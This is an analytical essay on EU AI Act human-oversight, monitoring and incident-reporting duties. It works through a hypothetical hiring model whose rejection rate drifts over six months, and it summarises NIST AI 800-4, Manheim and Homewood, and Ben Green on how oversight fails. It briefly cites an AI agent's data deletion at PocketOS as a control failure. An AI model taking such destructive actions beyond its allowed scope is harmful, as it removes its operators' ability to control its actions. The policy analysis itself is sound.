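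Article 14 qualifies all five of its oversight requirements with "as appropriate and proportionate". An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment to find out whether the overseer would notice a fault and press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines this problem.

The EU AI Act requires awareness of automation bias but does not require preventing it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe how responsibility for the bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider of hiring software might comply by putting a warning on the screen, while the employer decides whether a recruiter has 20 seconds or five minutes for each application.

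*Article 14* sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers may waive this for police and border control. If each reviewer catches 40% of false matches, together they catch 64% if they err independently, but only 40% if both trust the machine on the same cases.

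The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the financial sector's rules on internal governance.

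### A recruitment model that drifts for six months

A hypothetical retailer receives 3,000 job applications a month and buys a new screening model, which goes live in January 2028. The model rejects 60% of applicants that month, and the rate then rises by two percentage points a month to 72% in July. By the end of July, it has rejected 1,260 more people than it would have at the January rate.

The retailer has to monitor the model according to the vendor's instructions. If these don't mention the rejection rate, the retailer may comply without ever checking it. The vendor has to collect and analyse data on the model's performance throughout its life. Individual recruiters are unlikely to notice such a change, because someone who checks 150 applications a month would see only three more rejections.

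The retailer could detect the rise by comparing each month's rate with January's. A limit of four points above January would rarely trigger a false alarm, and the rate would probably cross it by the end of April, when the rise is six points. If the retailer suspended the model then, it would avoid 900 of the 1,260 extra rejections.

The average also doesn't show which groups are rejected more often. Suppose a fifth of the applicants are over 50, and their rejection rate climbs from 60% to 88% while everyone else's climbs to 68%. By April the gap is already ten points, but the retailer will find it only by comparing age groups. The Omnibus lets deployers of high-risk systems process more sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary.

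The retailer may stop using the model at any time. It must stop once it has reason to think that using the model as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as the right not to be discriminated against. It doesn't need proof, which is consistent with the stopping rule from the Knight Capital case. The vendor must correct, withdraw or disable a model that no longer meets the Act's requirements, and regulators can also order a stop.

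Suspension would require about 250 hours of reading a month, at five minutes per application. Correcting past decisions would take longer, because nobody can tell which of the 12,060 people rejected between February and July were the extra 1,260. Rereading all of their applications would take about 1,000 hours, and some of the jobs would no longer be open.

The logs may not last long enough either. If the retailer first investigates on August 1, it could already have lawfully deleted all of January's logs, the only record of how the model behaved before the drift. The vendor may hold the logs instead if it runs the model on its own servers. The Act also doesn't list exactly what a recruitment log must contain. A useful one would record the model version, the score, the cut-off and the recruiter's final decision.

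### Whether the drift is a modification

A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A modified system needs a new assessment. The cause of the retailer's drift therefore matters:

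| Cause of the rising rejection rate | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Different people apply, and the model stays the same | No |
| The vendor makes an update that its original assessment covered | No |
| The vendor makes an unplanned update that breaks a requirement | Yes |
| The retailer retrains the model in an unplanned way that breaks a requirement | Yes, and the retailer takes on the provider's duties |

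Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints the Act's text, including the rules under which a deployer can become a provider. In the first two rows, the retailer and the vendor must still monitor the model and deal with any risk.

The definition refers to a single change and gives no method for adding up small ones. A vendor could make twelve updates in a year, each too minor to affect compliance, and end up with a very different model. A monitor that compares each version only with the previous one can also miss this cumulative change.

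### When a report is due

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A higher rejection rate alone doesn't meet this definition, but unlawful discrimination against older applicants would, because it breaches those laws.

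Once the retailer identifies such an incident, it must immediately tell the vendor and then the regulator. The vendor must report as soon as it establishes that the model probably caused the incident. The law firm Jones Walker puts the final deadline at 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity and type. Discrimination would normally have the 15-day deadline, counted from the day the vendor or the retailer becomes aware of the incident.

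Suppose an analyst finds the age gap on August 10 and the retailer's lawyers conclude on August 21 that it is probably unlawful. The report is then due by August 25 or September 5, depending on which day counts as awareness. A report by either date would be on time, even though the drift began in February. The vendor must also inform the regulator before any investigation that alters the model in a way that could obscure the cause, so it can't retrain the model first.

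The report usually goes to a national regulator. Under the Omnibus, it goes to the Commission's AI Office if the vendor built the tool on a general-purpose model from its own company or group.

Compared with the three delays, the Act's time limits are uneven:

| Stage | Duty | Limit in days or hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitor the system | None |
| Decision | Suspend when there is reason to suspect an unacceptable risk | None |
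| Execution | Be able to halt the system safely | None |
| Notice of an unacceptable risk | Inform the vendor and regulator "without undue delay" | None |
| Report of a serious incident | Provider informs the regulator | 2 to 15 days from awareness |

The Act could have required each provider to set and justify its own time limit for detecting incidents. A single limit for all systems would be hard to set, because a day is far too long for a robotaxi and far too short for a hiring model. As it stands, a company that monitors poorly becomes aware of incidents late, so its reporting deadline also starts late.

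### What NIST found about monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, record the challenges that practitioners face and set no requirements. They draw on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025, attended by staff from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They sort monitoring into six categories:

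- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service is consistent
- human factors, or how people and the system interact
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts on people.

On drift, participants asked how to tell when a model has become outdated and whether anyone had recorded a baseline. They wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. According to the literature, correct answers are often late, too expensive to obtain, or never available. The retailer will always have this problem because it will never learn how well most of the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

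Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the NIST researchers suggest this could mean the subject is underexplored. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", in which people change their behaviour as they use a system. If the retailer's recruiters gradually stopped reopening rejected applications, more people would lose their chance of a job even if the model's rejection rate stayed the same.

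Participants also said that companies have little reason to report incidents and that some vendors will build monitoring only if customers pay for it. The retailer might not ask for monitoring, because a model that rejects more applicants leaves its recruiters with less to read.

How often to monitor appears only as an open question, and the answer depends partly on volume. At an employer with 100 applications a month, a rise would have to reach about 21 points to stand out as clearly from chance in a monthly comparison, so the employer would probably miss the entire 12-point drift. A vendor that pooled data from 30 such employers could detect the drift as quickly as the retailer, which is a good argument for the provider's separate duty under Article 72.

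The NIST researchers coded comments and papers by theme, so their counts show what experts discuss and can't measure how often monitoring fails. The workshops also took place before most of the incidents described above involving coding agents and AI laboratories.

### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that laws use "oversight" for two things. People or software exercise control before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight uses policy, governance or review after the event to find failures, repair them or discourage new ones, and it can prevent harm only if it leads to control.

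At the retailer, preventing the model from rejecting anyone without a recruiter's approval is control, and so is suspending the model after a bad monthly review of rejection rates. The review itself is oversight. Article 14 is titled "Human oversight", but its override and stop button are forms of control in this sense. The duties to monitor and report are closer to oversight.

Manheim and Homewood accept that the boundary between oversight and control is not always clear. They count a person's live monitoring of a system and intervention in it as "active oversight", which looks much like control. They give the example of a factory inspector, whom a manager could describe as part of the production line or as a separate check on it.

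The distinction between control and oversight is still useful because they fail for different reasons. Control fails when the system is too fast or too complex for the person in charge, as with the deletion at PocketOS. Oversight fails when nobody detects the error or when the harm can't be reversed. Manheim and Homewood therefore want developers and deployers to name each risk, explain how the chosen method deals with it and state how that method could fail, rather than just say that a human is involved.

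### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a stronger criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can justify adopting a poor algorithm by saying a person will check it, then blame that person when the check fails.

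Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. An employer has no voters to answer to, so a regulator would have to review the retailer's justification and evidence instead.

Defenders of the Act can accept that people often miss errors and still support its duties, because someone must have the authority to stop the system, logs must exist, and a named company must answer for the result. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, says that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong.

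Recent evidence mostly supports the first half of Green's argument. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, and a Waymo remote agent wrongly answered a simple question about a school bus. Recruiters may find drift even harder to catch, since each rejection can look reasonable on its own. Anthropic's automatic check blocked most of the dangerous commands given to the testers, so a law that accepted only human approval would have favoured the weaker safeguard. Article 14 avoids this by letting providers build safeguards into the system.

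The evidence on legitimacy is mixed. UnitedHealth defends its refusals of nursing care by saying that doctors make them, which is the use of human oversight that Green warns about. But it had also promised in a contract that clinicians would decide, and because of that promise, part of the patients' lawsuit survived and they kept their access to internal records. A legal duty of human oversight could give rejected applicants a similar way to challenge an employer.

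This kind of accountability is slow, as the length of that lawsuit shows, and it depends on keeping records. One British hospital trust's platform deleted X-ray data after 30 days. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is a clear improvement, but the retailer would need at least a year of logs to study a slow change properly.

The duties are therefore worth having for the authority and records they secure, but a company should not rely on human review as protection until it has tested how well the review works. Each month, the retailer could add 50 invented applications that the model wrongly rejects and count how many of those rejections its recruiters overturn. If they overturn five of the 50, the retailer should stop relying on them to catch the model's errors.

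The Commission could improve detection in the same way by using its 2027 guidance on monitoring plans to ask each provider how large a change it would detect and how soon. The screening model's provider might say it would detect a six-point rise in the rejection rate within three months at an employer that receives 3,000 applications a month. Regulators could then check the claim against the logs.
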